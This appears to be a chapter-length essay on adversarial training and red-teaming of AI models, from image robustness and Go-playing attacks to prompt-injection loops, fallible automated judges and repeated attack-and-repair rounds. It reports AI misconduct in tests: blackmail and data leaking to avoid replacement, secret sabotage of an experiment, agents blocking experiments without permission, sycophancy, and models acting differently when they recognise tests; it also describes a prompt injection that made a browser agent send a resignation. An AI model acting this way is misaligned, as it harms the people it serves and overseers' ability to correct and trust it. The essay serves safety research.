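Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks to sort photographs into 100 classes while under attack. The 32 attacks were of five types, at several strengths. L∞ attacks can change every colour value, but only slightly. L2 attacks limit the overall size of the change, so they can alter some pixels more than others. Elastic deformation bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber.

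Training against strong elastic deformation made the networks better at resisting it but worse at resisting every other type of attack. Training against L2 gave slightly less protection against L∞ attacks than training against L∞, the more common choice, but more protection against all the others. Kang and colleagues warn that testing at a single strength can hide such effects, since a network may resist weak attacks of one type but fail against strong ones.

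Sometimes no amount of training can repair both kinds of failure. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple classification task. Suppose a program has to tell cats from dogs using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is nearly always +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Each weak clue averages +0.02 for a cat and −0.02 for a dog, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 for a cat and −200 for a dog, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign identifies the animal correctly about 98% of the time.

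Now consider two attackers:

- The first may change every clue by up to 0.04. That barely affects the strong clue, but it can move the sum of the weak ones by 400, so that a cat's weak clues look exactly like a dog's.
- The second may change the clues by a total of 2. That is enough to flip the strong clue from −1 to +1, but it can move the sum of the weak ones by at most 2.

When the strong clue points to a cat and the weak ones to a dog, the animal may be a cat that the first attacker altered or a dog that the second altered. The two cases look identical, so any program that gets one right gets the other wrong. Its average error under the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than guessing. A program can resist the first attacker by relying on the strong clue or the second by relying on the weak ones, but it can't resist both.

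Real images contain more clues than this, and the conflict is milder. On handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, networks trained against several types of attack at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each type alone. Tramèr and Boneh also considered attackers who combine types, for example by adding a little noise and rotating the image slightly. A combined attack can be stronger than either type alone, so a network that resists each type separately may still fail against two together.

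Nobody has proved a comparable conflict for language models, but the shop could run into a similar one. Training against leaks pushes the model to withhold addresses, while training against unhelpful answers pushes it to give them. If the model can't tell from the conversation whether the address belongs to the person asking, fixing one failure causes the other. To avoid both, it would need more information, such as the login record.

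### Removing a failure or hiding it

One of Tramèr and Boneh's networks for recognizing handwritten digits seemed to resist three types of attack, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't rely on gradients. The training had made the remaining failures harder for gradient attacks to find, an effect called gradient masking.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between hiding a failure and removing it. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and others with RL, in which the network guesses a label and earns a reward if the guess is right. They also made a version of each with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under four tests, which have different limits, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

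| Test | Ordinary training | RL | Ordinary + adversarial training | RL + adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient attack | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Stronger gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Random search, no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Images that fool the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

Three of the four tests show that RL, which trains on no failures, leaves nearly all of them in place. Under the fourth, the basic attack, it seems to remove half. On the ordinary network, successive steps of this attack pointed in much the same direction, with an average similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the RL network the similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo some of the last. The gradients were also much smaller. The attack ran out of steps without reaching damaging images that were close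 by.

A developer who tested only with the basic attack would choose plain RL, which scored 55.8%, over RL with adversarial training, which scored 48.6%. But RL with adversarial training did better on every other test. Adversarial training removed failures, and it removed more when combined with RL.

The last row of the table suggests running the search on an unrepaired copy of the system, where it works well, and then testing the inputs it finds on the repaired system. If those inputs still cause failures, the repair has mainly made failures harder for the search to find. This check can expose a hidden failure but can't prove that a failure is gone, because the repaired system may still fail on other inputs.

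Even a network that withstands several standard attacks may fail against one designed for it. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) used 24 defended networks to compare AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that includes the stronger one in the table, with a program that designs an attack for each network. The program tries different attack methods and goals, and can attack a copy of the network with a gradient-blocking layer removed. For 10 of the 24 networks, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% additional damaging images. So the 36.3% that Zou and colleagues report for their best network may also fall when somebody designs an attack for it.

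Failures can stay hidden in a language model too. Suppose the shop's red-team model always uses the word "address", and training makes the customer-service model refuse whenever that word appears. The red-team model will then find no leaks, however often it is rerun, but a customer who asks where a neighbour's parcel is going will still get an answer.

### Training without a failing input

The repairs described so far all start from inputs that a person or a program found. Latent adversarial training is meant to work without them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, note that ordinary adversarial training struggles to fix failures that differ from the attacks it uses. They therefore attack the network's internal state instead of its input.

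A network processes an input x in layers. Call the early layers h and the later ones g, so that the output is g(h(x)). Ordinary adversarial training looks for a small change δ to the input that makes the loss, a measure of error, as large as possible:

loss of g(h(x + δ))

Latent adversarial training looks for a change to what the early layers produce:

loss of g(h(x) + δ)

In both cases the developer then trains the network to give the right output in spite of the change.

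Searching over internal states may help because many inputs can lead to the same state. Suppose garbled text, a forged memo and a rare dialect all put the shop's model in a state where it treats the customer as a colleague. A search over messages would have to find each of these inputs separately, while a search over internal states could find the shared state directly. Training on that state might then fix all three failures without anyone having written any of those messages.

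Casper and colleagues used the method to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model that only a particular trigger sets off. They did this without examples of the trigger. They also used the method to defend against classes of attack that they had kept out of training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version, which pushes the model's internal state toward a particular harmful behaviour. The developer needs to know which behaviour to prevent, but not how someone might trigger it.

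This method is the most direct attempt to remove failures nobody has found, and the trojan results show that it can work. But its search may waste training on internal states that no real message could produce, and it may miss failures that require a larger change to those states than the method permits. The developer also needs to know the right output for each training example, so the method can't target a failure that nobody would recognise as one.

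### From chat to agents

Developers mostly hope for a simpler kind of carry-over, in which a model that learns to behave well in conversation also behaves well when it acts by itself. Anthropic found that this did not happen with Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user, without tools. Such training had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but it did not prevent blackmail in test scenarios where the model worked as an agent.

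They considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was that the training hadn't covered these situations. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet about how AI systems act in dramatic stories. The misbehaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

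Yet chat training can carry over to agents if the model has learned the reasons behind it. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained models on documents that discuss how an AI should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations without tools. They tested each model as a company's email agent that discovered it might be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

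| Model | Before | Conversations that include reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misbehaviour. Neither the documents nor the conversations achieved anything close to this alone.

In a smaller experiment in the same work, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The conversations were compatible with both rules, and the documents determined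 which one each copy learned. Similarly, a thousand examples of withholding Mrs Jones's address are compatible with both "protect other customers' data" and "never mention a street".

These results do not demonstrate that training removes failures nobody knew about. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote their documents to address self-preservation, which the test measured. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the team compared many versions of its training data on this kind of test, and each comparison made the test a little less independent of the training.

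In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later used Petri to explore new scenarios with newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Five Claude models, all released after Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail problem, never did so in 100 runs. But in 39 of those runs, they blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team about it.

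One could read this as the fix carrying over to secret misbehaviour but not to open disobedience. The experiment can't confirm that, because it didn't include a Claude model from before the fix. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by trying it on particular models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't rank the models fairly. The experiment does show that a model can score almost perfectly on the old scenarios and still have failures that a search of new ones can find.

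### What makes carry-over wide or narrow

The answers in the training data can matter more than the inputs. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on users' ethical dilemmas, with replies that Claude had written and then revised to fit its constitution. The model misbehaved in about 1% of the agent tests. Without the revision, the rate was 19%. Both versions covered the same kinds of dilemmas, so the search for inputs can't explain the difference. Yun and colleagues trained their models on plain refusals, and richer replies to the same prompts might have produced more carry-over.

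Explaining a rule also seems to work better than adding detail to it. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared documents that stated five rules with documents that added either reasons or many sub-rules, at equal length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but they differed more in how often the model misused its safety rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, that rate fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with sub-rules. More data can make up for some of the documents' benefit. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, although both misbehaviour rates were by then too close to zero for the test to distinguish.

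Varying the context around the requests used in training also helps. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chats containing harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed. The model's behaviour as an agent then improved faster during training. The improvement was small, but it didn't require finding any new failures. Presumably the model had partly learned to behave well in conversations that looked like chat, and the additions made that cue less reliable.

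Most importantly, the two failures must share a cause that the training can change. If the shop's model reveals a neighbour's phone number because it hasn't learned that other customers' data is private, then training on leaked addresses, with reasons, has a good chance of fixing both. The shared-address leak has a different cause. The model looks up the wrong order and treats it as belonging to the person asking, so it could still read out the neighbour's order even after learning to keep other customers' data private.

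## What happens when finding and training are repeated?

One round of training usually leaves some failures, so developers search the repaired model again and train it on what they find. Suppose the shop's red-team model makes the customer-service model leak in 40% of attempts in the first round, 10% in the second and 1% in the third. Each round may have exposed harder failures until few were left, or the customer-service model may have adapted to this red-team model while other leaks stayed just as common. The falling leak rate is consistent with both explanations, so to tell which is right, the shop needs a search that wasn't used in training.

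Ordinary software has a version of this problem, which Boris Beizer called the pesticide paradox in his textbook *Software Testing Techniques*. He wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual" (excerpted in textarcana, 2011, *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*).

Bugs in ordinary programs are only loosely comparable to insects that evolve resistance to a pesticide, because bugs don't change. A test method stops finding bugs because developers have already fixed the ones it can reach, leaving those in regions where it rarely detects bugs. A trained model is more like the insects, because training changes it in response to the search. It may learn to recognise the attacker's habits instead of learning the rule the developer intended.

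### A robot that trips

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots, retrained one of them and attacked it again. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against old versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as many steps.

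The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 87% of games, compared with 48% for a normal one. The runner won 99% of games when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so seeing the blocker must have caused the falls.

Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. The new blocker lay flat and tripped the runner. It also beat the original runner, which suggests that the retraining had not created this weakness.

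The repair helped somewhat, because the next attacker had to make physical contact to win. But a runner retrained only against the adversarial blocker lost the ability to play against a normal one. A runner trained against both did better, but still lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, up from 48%.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially good at their games, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

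Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

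Repeating the search against the patched program revealed a much more serious weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo often remains almost certain of winning until one move before the capture. The patched program lost 96% of games to this attacker even when it examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

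The ring attack worked as well on the unpatched program as on the patched one. The patch had completely removed one failure region and left a larger one untouched, as repairs to ordinary software often do.

KataGo's developers then tried to train the weakness away. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the new versions, increasing its training time by about half. It won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, using a slight variation on the same attack. It needed more computing power for each gain in its win rate than the original attacker had. The researchers thought that much more training of this kind might eventually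 make KataGo too computationally demanding to exploit.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on ring positions for a year or more. They put an older version through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network type caused the weakness.

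In each of the nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved program. Each version quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games, and the final version also beat all the earlier attackers. A developer who saw only these results would have thought the repair had worked.

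The table shows how the defences did against attackers trained after each defence was complete. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the defender.

| Defence | New attacker | Positions defender examined per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute ÷ defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
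| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice on ring and gift positions, to May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack, continued from earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack, from an early starting point | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack, from an early starting point | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
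| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for no good reason and ends up in a position where the rules forbid it to recapture. The 467% figure for the attack on the transformer is high partly because that program had received little training, and partly because the figure includes the compute used for the original ring attacker.

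The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. An attacker that started from an early point in training, before it had learned any ring attack, rediscovered one and won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at that setting. However, the attacker that continued from earlier rounds still won 42% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

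The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The undefended version won 66% of games against the final version when both examined 4,096 positions per move. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender on them.

Nearly all the effective attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. A person who understands one can defend against all of them by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. Tseng and colleagues concluded that KataGo did not generalise smoothly from one variation to the next. Each round of training seems to have fixed a small group of failures and left similar ones in place. The researchers thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, if developers could find the attacks with less computing power.

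### An injury filter

Go has a small set of legal moves, and its rules decide who won. A language task has far more ways to fail, and somebody has to judge each one. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tried repeated search on a deliberately simple language task. One model added a sentence to a story, and a classifier had to reject any addition in which a character was injured.

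After training a first classifier, they collected failures in three ways:

1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those stories, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also missed.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

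They retrained the classifier after each stage, keeping the total number of training examples the same. They then measured how long contractors took to find a new failure:

| Contractors' method | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

When each failure takes twice as long to find, a contractor finds about half as many per hour. That is an improvement, but half an hour's work would not stop a determined attacker. The failures people found in the final classifier also fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often, so most of them were old failures that training had missed, as with the runner's weakness to tripping.

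Errors on ordinary stories did not change measurably. In a test of about 100,000 random examples, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the first and final classifiers each missed two. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the rate. All versions missed so few injuries because they were very strict, and they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples.

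The contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a story implying that somebody had died earlier. When the researchers used the same tool to attack the classifiers, they tried different tactics and found more blatant injuries. The half-hour a contractor took to find a failure was therefore a poor measure of how hard the worst failures were to find.

### Twenty rounds with human writers

The injury project updated its classifier only once during each stage of human writing, so contractors could reuse a trick many times before training stopped it from working. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) retrained their model after each of 20 rounds. The model had to decide whether a sentence followed from a short passage. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences about ten passages and earned a bonus for each valid sentence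 that fooled the model.

Two other groups wrote the same number of sentences. One tried to fool a model that never changed, and the other worked without a model. The researchers then trained a model on each group's sentences and tested all three models on nearly 1,000 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences produced the best model. By the twentieth round, the model trained on sentences written to fool the constantly updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It got 84.4% right, compared with 93.2% for people.

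Training on a single round of adversarial questions made Kaushik and colleagues' models worse on ordinary ones, so the number of rounds may matter a great deal. Updating the model also seems to have forced the writers to vary their approach. Over the rounds, they fooled it less and less often and their sentences became more complex. Writers facing a model that was not updated fooled it about as often at the end as at the start.

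The benefit did not spread beyond the ten passages. On two established tests with other material, all three models did about as well as the model they started from. Wallace, Williams and colleagues made the task small so that 20 rounds could cover much of it. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot would need far more data to cover a similar share of what users ask.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

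By late 2025, OpenAI was running a similar loop on its Atlas browser, a product with real users. The browser's agent can read web pages and emails, and can click and type for the user, which exposes it to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for these attacks with a language model trained by RL.

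The attacker drafts an attack and tests it in a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond. Unlike outsiders, the attacker can see the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It revises the draft several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the kinds of attack that still work, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025.

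OpenAI reported that the attacker found strategies that appeared neither in the company's human testing nor in outside reports. This is evidence that the automated search reached failures that people had missed. But the company did not report how many new strategies there were, how much work the human testers had done, or whether they had found anything the attacker missed. It also gave no attack success rates from before and after retraining. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the changes had measurably reduced successful attacks.

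OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), thought that searches like this can catch obvious failures but don't address the underlying problem, which is that the agent lacks clear limits on whose instructions it should follow. If he is right, each round of finding and training would remove some attacks but leave their cause in place.

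### Training attacker and defender together

In the Atlas loop, the attacker searches for failures in an agent that OpenAI retrains from time to time. In self-play, the developer trains both sides together, so each keeps facing a stronger opponent.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. The attacker loses reward for prompts that resemble its earlier successes. The defender scores −1 for a harmful reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful, so it can't earn the top score by refusing everything. The judge is trained on labels set by a majority vote of several other models. Retraining the judge matters in a long loop because a failure that a fixed judge misses could survive every round.

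After ten rounds, attacks from one public collection succeeded against the largest defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%. On another collection, the rate fell from 13.9% to 4.4%. The defender's scores on reasoning tests hardly changed. But both collections are fixed, and KataGo's defenders also did well against fixed attacks, so these results don't show how the defender would do against a new attacker.

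OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, its prompt injection attacker, against a varied group of defending models. The defenders earned reward for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training each main model since GPT-5.3, and then used the finished attacker to help train GPT-5.6, so the released models had also been through several rounds of attack and training.

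OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-Red includes the success rates that the Atlas report lacked, though for the company's main models instead of the browser agent. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a human competition, compared with 13% for people. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's ordinary abilities did not suffer, and it did not start refusing legitimate requests.

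GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. The test scenarios were new, but GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so the rate may be low partly because the model had been trained against GPT-Red's methods.

### When repetition helps

An attacker that continues from the previous round tends to refine the attacks it has already learned. In the Go experiments, attackers that built on earlier ring attacks found new rings, and these worked even when KataGo examined many positions. The researchers found the gift attack by restarting an attacker from an early point in its training, before it had learned ring attacks. Restarting doesn't guarantee variety, since another restarted attacker rediscovered the ring. But Yun and colleagues also reset their attacker between rounds and found more kinds of failure, so developers have good reason to run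 some restarted attackers alongside the continuing one.

The defender also needs to keep training on old failures. KataGo's training data in the nine-round experiment still included games from every earlier round, and Tseng and colleagues think this is why the final version could beat all the earlier attackers. If a shop trained its model only on this month's leaks, last month's might return. The shop would also need to include plenty of ordinary conversations in the training data, or the model could lose the ability to deal with normal customers, as the runner lost the ability to deal with a normal blocker.

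Finally, the developer needs a search whose results aren't used in training. The shop could hire testers who have never seen the red-team model's attacks to look for leaks after the last round. If they find leaks about as easily as similar testers did before the first round, the shop's model has mostly adapted to the red-team model. If the shop then trains on the leaks these testers found, it needs a different search for the next check.

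## Which failures does no search report?

Running a new search after the last round of training helps only if somebody recognises the failures it reaches. If the old judge evaluates the results, it will still miss the kinds of failure it missed before.

The shop's judge, which looks only for street addresses, would still pass the reply about Mrs Jones's blue house. Suppose three independent searches each reach 90% of the messages that draw out such descriptions. Together they reach 99.9% of these messages (1 − 0.1³), but the judge flags none of the replies, so the shop learns of no failures to repair. Just one of these searches, with a judge that recognised half of the descriptions, would have reported 45% of the messages.

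### Failures the judge mislabels

For their *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) labelled 600 attempts to get dangerous help from language models and compared their labels with an automated judge's. The two agreed 89% of the time. The judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successful, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11% in computer hacking. The judge probably missed so many because it counted an attempt as successful only if three separate scores all passed a threshold.

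If the judge missed failures at random, a region that the search hit three times would go unreported only 1.3% of the time (0.236³). The difference between biology and hacking suggests that the misses are partly systematic. If the judge always misses one kind of reply, finding more replies of that kind will not get the failure reported.

A developer can't tell from the overall agreement rate which kind of mistake to expect. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, describes a judge that agreed with people on 91% of 500 replies, about the same rate as Timm and colleagues' judge. The *SARSteer* judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones as unsafe. Training on its verdicts could teach a model to refuse harmless requests, while training on the verdicts of Timm and colleagues' judge would leave failures in place.

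Judges do much worse on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four published judges did little better than guessing on average. A different automated judge had already flagged every reply in the study, so the obvious refusals that any judge gets right were missing. This also means the study can't show how many failures the flagging judge missed.

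Tests that programmers write are also used to judge code, and they miss some failures. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some rejections were only about style, but in other cases the change had not solved the original problem. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after review.

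### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

A developer might add more judges and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven model families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

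k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the total above 1/r, or about 2.6. Some of the items were ones on which people disagree, so not every "error" was a clear mistake.

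Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 in their main panel, which made ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Upgrading the judges may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by vote.

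A judge can also miss failures because it resembles the model under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer, and that they particularly overrate models from their own provider. If the shop's judge and its customer-service model both treat some private information as public, the judge will approve leaks of that information.

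### Attackers that find the judge's mistakes

An attacker gets the same reward for a false alarm, where the judge flags a harmless reply, as for a real failure. Even an attacker that learns nothing can collect false alarms by trying often enough. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, independently each time, there is a 63% chance that it flags at least one in 100.

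*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how much this can distort a comparison. One attack samples many replies and keeps the one that a judge scores as most harmful. On one model, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but it ranked last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia used RL to train an attacker against the bank's safeguards, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge (*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*). They picked out 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successes but whose explanations from the judge didn't seem to match the attacker's goal. One researcher checked them by hand and found that none had achieved the goal. A second automated judge rejected 223 of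 these false successes but accepted the other 51.

Liu and colleagues warn that a judge's error doesn't prove the attacker has learned to exploit it. They also selected suspicious cases, so the figure of 274 doesn't measure how common such errors are. Still, rewarding false successes pushes the attacker towards more of them, so less of the search goes to finding real failures. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded only because of a scoring error.

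### What a falling count can mean

False alarms at least appear in the results, where a person can check them. Missed failures don't, and training can increase their share. Suppose the shop's model leaks in 100 of 10,000 conversations and the judge catches 80 of them. The shop trains the model on the flagged leaks, and the judge then flags only eight. At least two outcomes fit that result:

| | Leaks flagged | Leaks missed | All leaks |
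|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After, if all leaks became rarer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| After, if half of the leaks that disappeared from the count took a form the judge misses | 8 | 56 | 64 |

The judge measures a 90% reduction whether training removes the leaks or makes them harder for the judge to detect. Training rewards any reply the judge passes, including one with a leak it doesn't detect. Such replies can become more common without the model intending to deceive. The measured improvement can therefore be much larger than the real one, as with image classifiers whose failures became harder for an attack to find.

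People could tell the two outcomes apart by reading 1,000 randomly chosen replies that the judge had passed. They would find five or six leaks on average in the bad case and most likely none in the good one. This works only if the readers recognise leaks that the judge misses.

### Failures no specification mentions

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of bringing up goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. A specification is unlikely to mention goblins, so a judge that follows one would pass these replies.

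The scoring had caused the habit. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and a reward used to train it happened to favour metaphors about creatures. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of all replies but contained two thirds of the goblin mentions, roughly 80 times as many per reply as other styles. Further training then spread the habit to those styles.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing that model for coding.

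The goblin habit is harmless, but a reward could encourage a more serious habit in the same way. GPT-4o's sycophancy also reached users partly because none of OpenAI's release tests measured it.

### Harms that build up

Some harms are not visible in any single reply. A user may come to depend emotionally on a chatbot over months of conversations in which every answer is kind and reasonable, so a judge that reads one answer at a time has nothing to flag. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where its safeguards need strengthening. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes a later update meant to help the model detect risks that emerge gradually.

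Other harms appear only across many users. Suppose the shop's model refuses 10% of refund requests written in fluent English and 12% of equally valid requests written in broken English. Each refusal might look defensible on its own. The shop would need about 3,800 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Collecting more conversations won't help unless somebody also compares the groups.

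Kohli cites research by Jiang and colleagues on another collective effect, the "artificial hivemind", in which different language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. A conventional story idea does little harm to one person, but it might be a problem if millions of people get much the same idea. A judge that scores each answer separately for quality would give all of them good marks.

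### Tests and real use

A developer can also learn little about real use even when the judge grades every test correctly. For example, GPT-5.4 produced extremist content for users but none on OpenAI's hard prompts. More realistic prompts can help.

The problem is harder if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. A model might misbehave in 5% of the episodes it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 98% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. More tests of the same kind would only measure that 0.1% more precisely.

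Training can widen this gap. A developer who chooses between training methods by their test scores may choose one that mainly makes the model better at recognising tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any training method that increased the model's ability to recognise tests. They still describe their evaluations only as proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

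### Ten failures that had a measure

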